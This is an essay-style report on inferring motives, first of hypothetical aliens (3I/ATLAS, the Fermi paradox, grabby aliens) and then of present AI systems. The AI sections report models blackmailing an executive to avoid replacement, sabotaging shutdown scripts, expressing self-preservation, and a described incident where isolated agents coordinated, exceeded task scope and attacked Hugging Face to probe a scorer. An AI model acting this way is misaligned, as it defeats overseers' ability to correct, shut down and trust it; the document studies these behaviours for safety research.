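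Döbler and Carbon's requirements are plausible but too general for us to infer much about motives. They need more assumptions to say more. They suggest that detectable technology requires some social life, because dividing up work and passing on knowledge make large projects easier. That may be true of creatures with short lives and limited memories, but a single machine that lasted a million years might not need others.

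The journalist Denyse O'Leary, in Mind Matters' *Exopsychology*, objected that an earlier version of the proposal described a discipline without a subject, because nobody has found even an alien bacterium. Her objection doesn't apply to research on what people believe about aliens, which psychologists can already do. It is stronger against the study of alien minds, which John Baird, a psychologist who considered the idea in 1987, conceded would have to wait for first contact. Until then, exopsychologists can find hidden assumptions in an argument, but they can't test their own assumptions on an actual alien.

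### 3I/ATLAS

In July 2025 astronomers discovered 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object to enter the solar system. Later that month the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, Adam Hibberd and Adam Crowl suggested in a paper that it might be alien technology, possibly hostile. They called the paper largely a pedagogical exercise and said the object was most likely natural, probably a comet.

Their case rested mainly on the object's path, which passed fairly close to Venus, Mars and Jupiter. The path was tilted less than 5 degrees from the plane of the Earth's orbit, though the object was moving in the opposite direction to the planets. If paths come from all directions equally, the chance of that tilt and direction is (1 − cos 5°)/2, or about 0.2%. But a path with the same tilt in the planets' direction would probably have seemed just as suspicious, and including it doubles the chance to 0.4%.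 People might also have noticed many other coincidences, such as a close approach to Earth. Someone looking for odd features in a path is much more likely to find *some* odd feature than the particular one found here.

Loeb and his colleagues used motives to explain why aliens would choose this path. A small tilt would give a spacecraft easy access to the planets. When the object came closest to the Sun, the Sun would hide it from Earth, so it could brake there in secret. They based the suggestion of hostility on the "dark forest" idea that civilisations hide from one another and attack those they find. None of this was independent evidence that the object was artificial, because they chose the motives to fit a path that astronomers already knew. A friendly visitor might have taken the same route to see more planets.

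The paper did make the testable prediction that, if the object was a craft trying to reach Earth by the best route, it would arrive in late November or early December 2025. No craft arrived. 3I/ATLAS passed the Sun at the end of October and came no closer to Earth than about 270 million kilometres in December, on its way out of the solar system.

Meanwhile, telescope observations had matched what astronomers expect of a comet. The James Webb Space Telescope detected a cloud of gas, mostly carbon dioxide, along with water and dust. Breakthrough Listen pointed the Green Bank telescope at the object the day before its closest approach to Earth and found no artificial signal. The search could have detected a transmitter of about a tenth of a watt, weaker than a mobile phone. This limit is far stricter than any set for transmitters near other stars because the object was much closer, but it doesn't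 rule out a probe that wasn't transmitting at the time.

A comet has to give off gas when the Sun warms its ice, so finding the gas was evidence for the natural explanation. Someone could still say that hostile aliens would keep quiet and disguise their craft as a comet. But if such a craft might or might not send signals, and might or might not give off gas, none of these observations can be evidence for hostile aliens.

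## Inferring alien motives from the absence of evidence

Nobody has found an alien, an alien probe or an alien signal. Some scientists conclude that we are alone in the galaxy, and others that aliens exist but stay home, hide or wait. Many of these conclusions depend on assumptions about what aliens would want.

At lunch in Los Alamos in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where everybody was, meaning aliens. *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (Gray, 2016) examines letters that three of Fermi's companions wrote about the conversation in 1984. One of them, Herbert York, recalled Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, that civilisations might always judge it not worth the effort, or that they might not last long enough to try it. None of the three reported that Fermi doubted the existence of aliens.

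### From "they are not here" to "they do not exist"

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, Hart (1975) made the stronger claim that there are no other intelligent beings in the galaxy. He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from space on Earth now. He argued that if there were others in the galaxy, they would eventually have developed space travel and settled it, as we have settled the Earth.

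The conclusion follows if any such beings would have reached us by now and stayed. Hart defended this premise by rejecting four kinds of alternative explanation:

- **Travel is too hard.** Hart calculated that a nuclear-powered ship flying at a tenth of the speed of light would have to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel, which he considered modest.
- **They have not had time.** If every colony sent out ships of its own at that speed, settlers would cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that with pauses. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if two civilisations had reached this stage within 2 million years of each other.
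- **They came and left.** This doesn't explain why nobody else came and stayed.
- **They chose not to come.** Hart thought that no such choice could explain the absence of every civilisation.

Gray objects that Hart's argument also assumes that Earth would be among the settled worlds and that the settlements would last for millions or billions of years. Fact A is much stronger evidence against settlers than against small probes. Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, accepts Hart's conclusion but reports that nobody has mapped the solar system finely enough to rule out undetected probes.

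### Tipler's probes and Sagan's reply

Tipler (1980) replaced Hart's settlers with machines. Each probe would reach another planetary system, build copies of itself from local materials and send them on to further stars. He estimated that such probes could explore the galaxy in less than 300 million years. He adds that the senders would pay only for the first few (quoted in Centauri Dreams, *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell*, 2026). If every probe makes two copies in each generation, the total triples each time, and Ellery calculates that 24 generations would produce 424 billion probes.

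Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that this growth was a reason not to build the probes. Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* summarises their argument that the probes would spread like a virus and endanger their makers and every species they met. Newman and Sagan had also modelled settlement as diffusion and found that a civilisation whose population didn't grow might take about 10 billion years to fill the galaxy.

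Tipler imagines aliens that are curious or want company, and that trust their machines. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), he assumes outright that an intelligent species will leave its planet and never stop expanding. Sagan and Newman imagine cautious aliens that may keep their numbers steady. People vary in all these traits, so the human case doesn't favour either side.

Ellery answers that error-correcting codes could stop the probes from mutating, and that designers could limit the number of copies. If he is right, the probes are less dangerous than Sagan and Newman thought, but aliens might still not trust the safeguards. Both sides also appeal to the Copernican principle, that nothing about our place in the universe is special. Sagan used it to argue that other civilisations exist. Ellery reasons that other civilisations would have built self-replicating probes, since we are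 starting to, and concludes from the absence of probes that those civilisations don't exist.

### An explanation that covers everyone

Hart's best argument is that an explanation by motive has to cover every civilisation at every stage after it becomes able to travel. Suppose that the inhabitants of a planet of Vega were absorbed in spiritual contemplation in 600,000 BC. They might have lost interest by 599,000 BC, or by 598,000 BC. Even if they never did, their contemplation wouldn't explain why nobody came to Earth from Sirius or Altair.

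It also has to cover every group within a civilisation that could act alone. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, point out that aliens might differ among themselves as much as people do in their abilities, ethics and loyalties. Ignoring such differences is the monocultural fallacy described earlier, a term from Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*.

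Suppose that there are 1,000 civilisations and that each has a 99% chance of staying invisible to us. If they are independent, the chance that all of them do so is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If each civilisation contains ten independent factions, and each faction has a 99% chance of staying invisible, the chance falls to 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10^−44. With only three undivided civilisations it would be 97%, but Wright and colleagues note that anyone who makes this reply has accepted that civilisations are rare, much as Hart said.

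Multiplying the probabilities in this way is a mistake if one cause could affect all the civilisations. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that something keeps all 1,000 quiet, and that otherwise they behave independently as before. The chance of complete silence is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.10004,

which is more than 2,000 times as high. This changes how much we can learn from silence. If we start by thinking that an empty galaxy and one with 1,000 civilisations are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives these results:

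| Chance of a common cause | Chance that all 1,000 stay quiet | Chance that the galaxy is empty, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00004 | 99.996% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.10004 | 91% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50002 | 67% |

A common cause could be physical, which would require no assumption about motives. Drake (1985) discusses the proposal that space contains centimetre-sized particles that would destroy a fast ship, though he says studies of meteors don't support it. Wright and colleagues describe another proposal, in which gamma-ray bursts, enormous explosions of radiation, repeatedly sterilised large parts of the galaxy until recently. No civilisation would then have had much longer to develop than ours.

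The "zoo hypothesis", that aliens are leaving the Earth alone as a kind of nature reserve, could also explain every civilisation's absence by a single cause. If one early civilisation could keep all the others away from us, only that civilisation would need a motive to do so. But it would have to have enforced the rule against every faction for as long as there had been anyone to keep out.

Sagan and Newman's explanation, that civilisations don't build self-copying probes because the probes are dangerous, is weaker. Every civilisation might recognise the danger, but people often build things they know to be dangerous. Fear could explain the absence of probes across the whole galaxy only if every faction acted on it, or if the cautious ones stopped the rest.

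### Who would expand?

Matter and energy would help with many different goals, so expansion looks like a convergent instrumental goal. The economist Robin Hanson argues that even if very few civilisations expand, those are the ones we should expect to see. If 999 civilisations stay at their own stars and one spreads to a million, more than 99.9% of inhabited stars belong to the one that spread.

Hanson argues that selection favours colonists who travel further and settle more worlds, so they come to outnumber the rest, whatever most of their species would have preferred. He limits the argument to societies with enough internal competition for members to act on their own views. It also requires that at least one civilisation starts expanding and that nobody stops it.

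Since we see no civilisations spreading across space, Hanson inferred that at least one step between dead matter and a lasting interstellar civilisation must be extremely improbable. He called this obstacle the Great Filter. If life and intelligence arise easily, the improbable step may still be ahead of us.

An advanced civilisation might need relatively little energy to spread. In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that a civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could launch probes towards every galaxy within reach using about six hours of the Sun's output, less than a ten-trillionth of what the Sun will give off in its lifetime. According to Ellery, their work extends Fermi's question to about 2.5 million galaxies, if probes have been travelling at half the speed of light for the last 2 billion years. *Exploration of M31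 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) calculates that, even at a tenth of the speed of light, an average of one civilisation per galaxy would put about 500 civilisations within range of us.

These estimates assume machines that nobody has built, and sending probes has drawbacks besides the energy it takes. A probe sent at half the speed of light to a star 1,000 light years away would take 2,000 years to arrive, and its first report would take another 1,000 to come back. A civilisation that cared mainly about its living members would gain little from this. One that cared about the distant future might worry that its colonies would change their goals and become rivals, so wanting to preserve its own goals could be a reason to stay at home.

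Some goals need few resources. An AI that wanted only to count the grains of sand on Boracay would have no direct use for another galaxy, though it might still want to prevent a rival from taking the island. A civilisation with a strong government might also stop all its factions from leaving. That would be easiest before the first departure, because colonies thousands of light years apart can't quickly consult or police one another.

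*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) argues that fast exponential growth may be unsustainable for any civilisation, so the ones that last grow slowly. This one cause would affect all civilisations, but slow growth might not explain Fact A, the absence of extraterrestrials on Earth. Wright and colleagues calculate that even the slowest settlement of the galaxy would take less than a billion years.

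*The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019) gives a better reason to doubt Hart's inference, using a model of settlement that is designed to avoid assumptions about motives and in which settlements can die out. Suppose, for example, that a settlement lasts a million years on average and that its planetary system then stays empty for three million. At any time, only a quarter of the systems are inhabited, even though settlers are still spreading. The Earth could be in an empty region, as long as any earlier visitors left no traces that we would have noticed.

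### Waiting for a colder universe

In 2017 Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed that advanced civilisations might be *aestivating*, as some animals do when they sleep through the hot season. Their argument uses Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Space is now at about 2.7 K, so the minimum is about 2.6 × 10^−23 joules. Halving the temperature would double the number of erasures possible with the same energy. The universe cools as it expands, and they calculate that a civilisation that saved its energy until the universe was far colder could do about 10^30 times as much computing.

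The hypothesis seems to require very few assumptions about alien psychology, because computing would help with many goals and physics appears to provide the reason to wait. It does assume that the aliens are patient, that their goals last for an immense time, and that they can protect their resources from anyone less patient.

The physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, writing with Hanson in 2019, showed that the reason to wait was mistaken. A computer can get rid of the disorder it produces by transferring it to something more orderly, not only by releasing heat into space, as Sandberg and colleagues had assumed. For example, a computer with a memory full of errors and a second, blank memory can swap the contents of the two. Each blank bit takes up one bit of error, whatever the temperature of space. The universe today contains vast reserves of order that could absorb errors in the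 same way. Each bit of error would use up one bit of order, and waiting doesn't improve that rate.

Given the correction, aliens might still want to compute as much as possible, but they would not need to sleep first. Even if we guessed an alien's final goal correctly, we could get its behaviour wrong by misunderstanding how to achieve that goal.

### The chance that we are alone

If there are no other civilisations, we don't need alien motives to explain the silence. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord argue that we are more likely to be alone than people think. Most estimates of the number of civilisations ignore uncertainty by multiplying a single best guess for each factor in the Drake equation.

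"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives an example in which nine conditions must hold for a star to have a civilisation, each with a probability of 0.1. Among 100 billion stars we should expect 100 civilisations, and there is practically no chance of finding none. If we don't know the nine probabilities, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but there is about a 21% chance that the galaxy is empty. A few low probabilities are enough to make civilisations very rare, and the average stays at 100 because a few combinations of probabilities produce a great many civilisations.

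The real uncertainties are far larger, especially about how often life begins. When Sandberg and colleagues included them, they estimated a 53% to 99.6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39% to 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

These figures depend heavily on how low the estimates for the origin of life go. Someone who starts with a one-in-three chance that life begins less than once per observable universe must also give at least a one-in-three chance that we are alone. Kipping's ratio of about 13 to 1 in favour of a rapid origin on planets like the early Earth would reduce that starting chance to about 4% if a rapid origin were the only alternative, though intelligence could still be rare. The criticism weakens the particular figures more than the point about averages, since the expected number of civilisations can be 100 even when there is a good chance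 of none.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and three colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2021. If intelligence requires several hard steps, it should be much more likely to appear late in a planet's life. Some small stars will last for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours, which makes us seem surprisingly early.

Hanson and colleagues explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history by proposing a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", expand at a common speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent new civilisations from arising there. Creatures like us can therefore appear only early, before grabby civilisations arrive. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe and that we might meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

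We would not see an alien civilization coming if it expanded fast enough. Ignoring the expansion of space, if a civilization starts a billion light years away and spreads at half the speed of light, light from the start of its expansion reaches us a billion years before its frontier does. At 95% of the speed of light, the gap is only about 53 million years, which leaves little time for anyone to see it coming.

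Most civilisations in the model could still be quiet. But to expect even one other quiet civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy, we would have to assume that only about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations becomes grabby.

Not seeing any grabby civilisations is weak support for Hanson and colleagues' model, because they used that fact to estimate how fast such civilisations expand. Our own existence is similarly limited as evidence against destructive "infections", such as self-copying machines, because of an observation selection effect: we could only have evolved somewhere an infection hadn't reached. Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* describes a model in which any such infection should have spread through most of the universe by now, which seems incompatible with our being here until this effect is taken into account.

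If planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, we may not have arrived early, and there would be no puzzle to explain. Mills and colleagues' objections to hard steps, if correct, would also undermine the model, because it uses hard steps to calculate when civilisations should appear.

Astronomers could find direct evidence for one version of the model. If grabby civilisations expand more slowly than Hanson and colleagues estimate and change their surroundings only subtly, the edges of their territories should appear as huge circular arcs across the sky.

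## Attributing motives to present AI systems

Unlike astronomers, who have no alien behaviour to explain, researchers who study language models have more behaviour than they could ever read, and much of it is fluent English that seems to be about what the system wants. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot reportedly wrote to a user that, if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own. We would learn something about a person's motives if they said this, but it is less clear what we learn when a language model produces the same words.

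Developers train language models on text by people who wanted to live, along with many stories about machines that did. A model may have learned something from this text that works like the human desire to live, even though it didn't inherit a fear of death as an animal does. Or it may only imitate the way people express that desire. It might also resist being switched off for an unrelated reason, such as needing to stay on to finish a task. Morgan's canon doesn't help much here, because there is no agreed ranking of these explanations from lower to higher.

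### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests describing a chatbot as playing a character. Developers can turn a model trained only to predict text into a chatbot by starting the text with a short script about a helpful assistant. The model continues the script with the kind of thing such an assistant would say. Everything the user types becomes part of the script, so the character can change. The chatbot may play a rejected lover if the user writes like someone in a love triangle, or the rogue computer of science fiction if the user threatens it.

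Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot may answer "yes" and "no" consistently without having chosen one. If the player gives up, asks what the object was and then has the chatbot generate its answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of characters, since many fit the conversation so far and each reply rules some of them out. They note that a chatbot could commit itself by writing the object down where the user can't see it. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they may be more consistent in this game than the models of 2023.

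The account also yields tests for different kinds of falsehood. If a chatbot is making something up, it will give very different answers when asked again. If its training data is out of date, it will repeat the same mistake, as a model trained before the 2022 World Cup might keep naming France as champions. A chatbot playing a deceiver has to tailor its falsehoods to the listener. Shanahan and colleagues imagine one playing a dishonest car dealer, who misleads one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knows. An investigator could play both buyers and compare the answers.

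Apparent self-preservation is harder to test, partly because it isn't obvious what a chatbot would preserve. The character it plays might try to protect the computers it runs on, every running copy of the program, or only the present conversation. On the role-play account, what the character protects should depend on the story so far. If a system protected the same thing in every story, that would be evidence of a more stable goal.

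Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to models trained only on prediction. They say it is unclear how well the account applies after further training, and they cite an experiment in which some training on human feedback made models express a desire for self-preservation more often.

### Selecting a character

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, have since extended the account to models with further training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model first learns to simulate a huge range of characters, and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* adds that human-like behaviour seems to be the default, and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant that didn't behave this way.

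Marks and colleagues predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give the reply it contains. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. This would explain a result known as *emergent misalignment*, in which researchers trained models to write code with security flaws and the models then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. We wouldn't expect this if the training had taught only a habit of writing bad code, but a person who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways.

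A further experiment supports this explanation. When researchers used the same flawed code but changed the prompts to ask for it, the models did not become broadly malicious. Someone who writes flawed code on request is only following instructions. The code was the same, so the requests must have made the difference.

A model's stated motives may also come from fiction. Researchers wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged this goal. But it is a stock example in warnings about AI takeover, so the model probably learned it from those.

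The two accounts differ mainly on how stable the character is. In the 2023 account, a chatbot's character depends heavily on the conversation, while in the newer one, training gives the Assistant traits that we can use to predict its behaviour in new situations. For example, if Claude consistently refuses harmful requests, we can predict that it would also object to being retrained to comply with them. Researchers have found that the Assistant can still drift out of character, especially in emotional conversations.

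Some mistakes don't look like those of any character. Models have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and one concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 is correct and then told the user it was incorrect. Marks and colleagues compare this to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C, perhaps because the author believes it. The comparison is reasonable, but the theory becomes very hard to refute if human-like behaviour supports it and everything else counts as poor execution.

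Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything. They describe two extreme possibilities. The model might be like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask for its own purposes, or like a simulation that has no purposes and contains the Assistant as a person. We could predict much more from the Assistant's character in the second case. They recommend "anthropomorphic reasoning" about the Assistant, though under this report's definition such reasoning is anthropomorphism only where evidence is lacking. The experiments with flawed code are evidence that models generalise about character somewhat as people do, but not that they have human feelings.

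### The blackmail experiment

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on what models do when someone is about to replace them. In the best-known one, a model handled email for an invented company and had instructions to pursue a goal that the company was abandoning. It then found emails showing that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

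Anthropic then varied the story. When there was no conflict over goals or threat of replacement, the models behaved properly with very few exceptions. When there was only the threat of replacement, most still used blackmail, even though the emails said the new system had exactly the same goals. Some models wrote that they doubted this claim, some wrote that self-preservation was critical, and some cited ethical rules that didn't exist. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the set-up.

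The general argument that most goals require survival does not easily explain the result when the model faced only the threat of replacement. A robot whose only goal is that someone gets coffee has no reason to stop another robot from taking over the job, unless it doubts that the other robot will do it. Role-play explains the result more easily, because an affair, a deadline and a single incriminating email make a familiar plot. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic concedes in its own supplementary material that the story ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

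One finding counts against the idea that the models were knowingly acting in a story. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the trials in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. However, Anthropic didn't assign trials to these two groups at random, so whatever led the model to call a situation real may also have made blackmail more likely.

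In a passage reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the harmful behaviour came from "deliberate strategic reasoning" and not from confusion. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use, according to the same text. The experiment shows that many models could plan blackmail and would attempt it in this situation. It doesn't show how often they would do so elsewhere, and why they did it remains an open question.

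### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, used a simpler situation in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*. A model worked through a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, it received a notice that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Palisade counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. In early tests, Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, but three OpenAI models sometimes sabotaged the script: codex-mini in 12 of its 100 trials, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1.

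Rajamanoharan and Nanda looked for a more ordinary explanation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they stated in the prompt that obeying the shutdown took priority, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting shutdown. Models also always complied when asked to shut down only after finishing the problems.

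In the discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, one of the investigators compared the test to an escape room. If a player finds the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, the player might well assume that the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning often followed this pattern and raised the possibility that its real task was to get around the shutdown notice.

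A critic replied that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory of convergent instrumental goals predicts. The theory never required that the model value survival for its own sake. On this view, a clear instruction works because the model gives more weight to obeying it than to finishing the task, but nobody can write such an instruction in advance for every harmful shortcut. The investigators answered that a goal a user supplies in a prompt differs importantly from one that a model carries from one situation to the next. If users can set limits in plain language and have models obey them, the prompted goal is much easier to control.

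One of Palisade's researchers accepted most of the reanalysis, agreeing with Nanda that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. The researcher denied that Palisade had ever attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive. So the two sides disagreed mainly about how worrying that drive is.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Clearer and stronger instructions changed the results, but some models interfered with shutdown up to 97% of the time even when explicitly told not to. Models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade found this surprising because models are supposed to give the system prompt more authority.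 Unclear wording may explain the behaviour of some models, but it can't fully explain the behaviour of all of them.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) warns against generalising from the worst cases. It argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the claim that future systems will do so when the result would be a catastrophe. Palisade's trials support the first claim. The second would also require evidence that the behaviour persists as the stakes rise, which maths problems can't provide.

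### Telling the explanations apart

Four explanations have come up for why a model might resist being shut down:

- **Goal pursuit.** The model works out that staying on would help it achieve a goal.
- **Role-play.** It continues a story in which an AI would resist.
- **Unclear instructions.** It tries to do what the user wants but misjudges which instruction matters more.
- **Trained persistence.** Its developers rewarded it for finishing tasks, and it has a habit of getting past obstacles whether or not this helps.

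Each pair of explanations predicts a different result in at least one experiment.

| Explanations | Experiment | Different predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Goal pursuit or role-play | Replace the dramatic story with a dull one in which staying on is just as useful. | Goal pursuit: resistance continues. Role-play: it falls. |
| Goal pursuit or unclear instructions | State plainly that shutting down matters more than finishing. | Goal pursuit: resistance continues if the goal outweighs the order. Unclear instructions: it stops. |
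| Goal pursuit or trained persistence | Show the model that another copy will finish the task. | Goal pursuit: resistance stops. Trained persistence: it continues. |
| Role-play or unclear instructions | Give equally unclear instructions about something harmless. | Role-play: disobedience falls. Unclear instructions: it is as common as before. |
| Role-play or trained persistence | Test the model before and after its developers reward it for finishing tasks. | Role-play: little change. Trained persistence: resistance rises. |
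| Unclear instructions or trained persistence | Ask the model which instruction comes first, then run the test. | Unclear instructions: it gives the wrong answer or none. Trained persistence: it answers correctly and resists anyway. |

The fourth experiment follows a suggestion by Summerfield and colleagues. They describe a model instructed to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would call this a threat to humanity, though the conflict has the same form as a conflict between finishing a task and shutting down.

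These experiments are less decisive when more than one explanation is true. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result, for example, is strong evidence against a powerful desire to stay on but weak evidence against a slight one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that once the instructions are clear, a model that was only confused has a 95% chance of complying, one with a powerful desire to stay on has a 5% chance, and one with a slight preference that a clear order can outweigh has a 60% chance. Compliance then favours confusion over the powerful desire by 95/5, or 19 to 1, but over the slight preference by only 95/60, or about 1.6 to 1. Rajamanoharan and Nanda likewise don't rule out self-preservation as a motive. They say only that the behaviour in this test has too many other possible causes to be good evidence of it.

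### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think much research on AI "scheming" repeats mistakes made by psychologists who tried to teach language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child, and she learned 132 signs. When she saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild relatives.

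Terrace then recorded and counted everything Nim signed. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, much as people had prompted Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" had 16 signs and consisted of repeated requests for an orange. Nim might have learned only that signing a lot brought food. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

Summerfield and colleagues make four criticisms of the work on scheming:

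- **It relies on anecdotes.** Writers repeat a few striking transcripts without saying how often such things happen.
- **It often lacks controls.** In one study of chess, the model o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. But the study's definition of hacking also included unexpected moves, which might simply be bad ones.
- **Its theory is weak.** Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as evidence of scheming. In some studies they told a model to underperform and then reported that it could underperform, when it may only have been following instructions.
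- **It overinterprets.** A study that found models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use concluded that models "often know when they are being evaluated". Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program that can sort indoor from outdoor photographs doesn't know whether its own computer is indoors.

One good reply to Summerfield and colleagues is that a single case can prove that a behaviour is possible, and some of the papers they criticise claimed no more than this. A study of a model that hid insider trading said explicitly that it was not estimating how likely such behaviour was. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that other people then cite the papers as if they had shown more. Palisade's researcher similarly conceded that existence proofs, though useful, are not enough to understand how models behave.

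The comparison with apes is also imperfect. The excitement then was about grammar, which the apes never learned. Nobody doubts that language models can describe a deceptive plan, and often carry it out, when told to. The dispute is about what they do without being told, and Summerfield and colleagues accept that there are good theoretical reasons to think they could scheme. Controls are also much easier to run on software than on a chimpanzee. Palisade's 100,000 trials provide the counts that were demanded, although their meaning is still in dispute.

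### The Hugging Face incident

The critics' complaint that the scenarios are contrived applies less to an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve attacking software. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is a detailed attempt to attribute motives to AI systems that did real damage.

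METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than a wish to steal answers. The evidence came from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. METR had AI systems label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, allowing several reasons per agent.

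| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what was there | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The first two reasons are almost equally common, so the table alone doesn't show which mattered more. When METR asked for each agent's main reason, about 60% were classified as mainly wanting to understand the scorer and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or other agents' records. METR says the two reasons were often hard to tell apart.

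The agents' earlier actions are better evidence. Many had discovered that their tasks were impossible and had found another way to produce the answers. They didn't submit these answers because they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. These agents had little use for more answers, but they had a good reason to study the scorer.

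The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the answers the agents already had would have earned full marks. This shows why knowing a goal isn't enough to predict behaviour. Someone who knew only that the agents were aiming for a high score would have expected them to submit their answers and stop. To predict the attack, that person would also have had to know about the agents' false belief.

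METR says its investigators couldn't read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that it had sometimes been deceptive. The investigators also had no time to check the labels in the table carefully. We can be fairly confident that the agents were interested in the scorer, but less confident about the exact proportions.

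The agents' written reasoning might not show what caused their behaviour either. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often switched to that answer, but mentioned the hint in only 20–30% of cases.

Unclear instructions don't explain the attack well. The instructions told agents to use only one specified weakness in the target software. In the transcripts METR checked, agents often recognised that they were acting outside their task, and METR saw no case in which an agent decided that this was allowed. One agent reasoned that it should continue, even though the attack was out of scope, because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few agents considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

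A general survival instinct doesn't explain it well either. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the result. One agreed to accept "permadeath", which was another agent's condition for approving the test. These volunteers often believed that they had already ruined their own scores, so they had little to gain by staying on. That fits goal pursuit, but it doesn't explain why they helped the others. A researcher told METR that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might be the reason.

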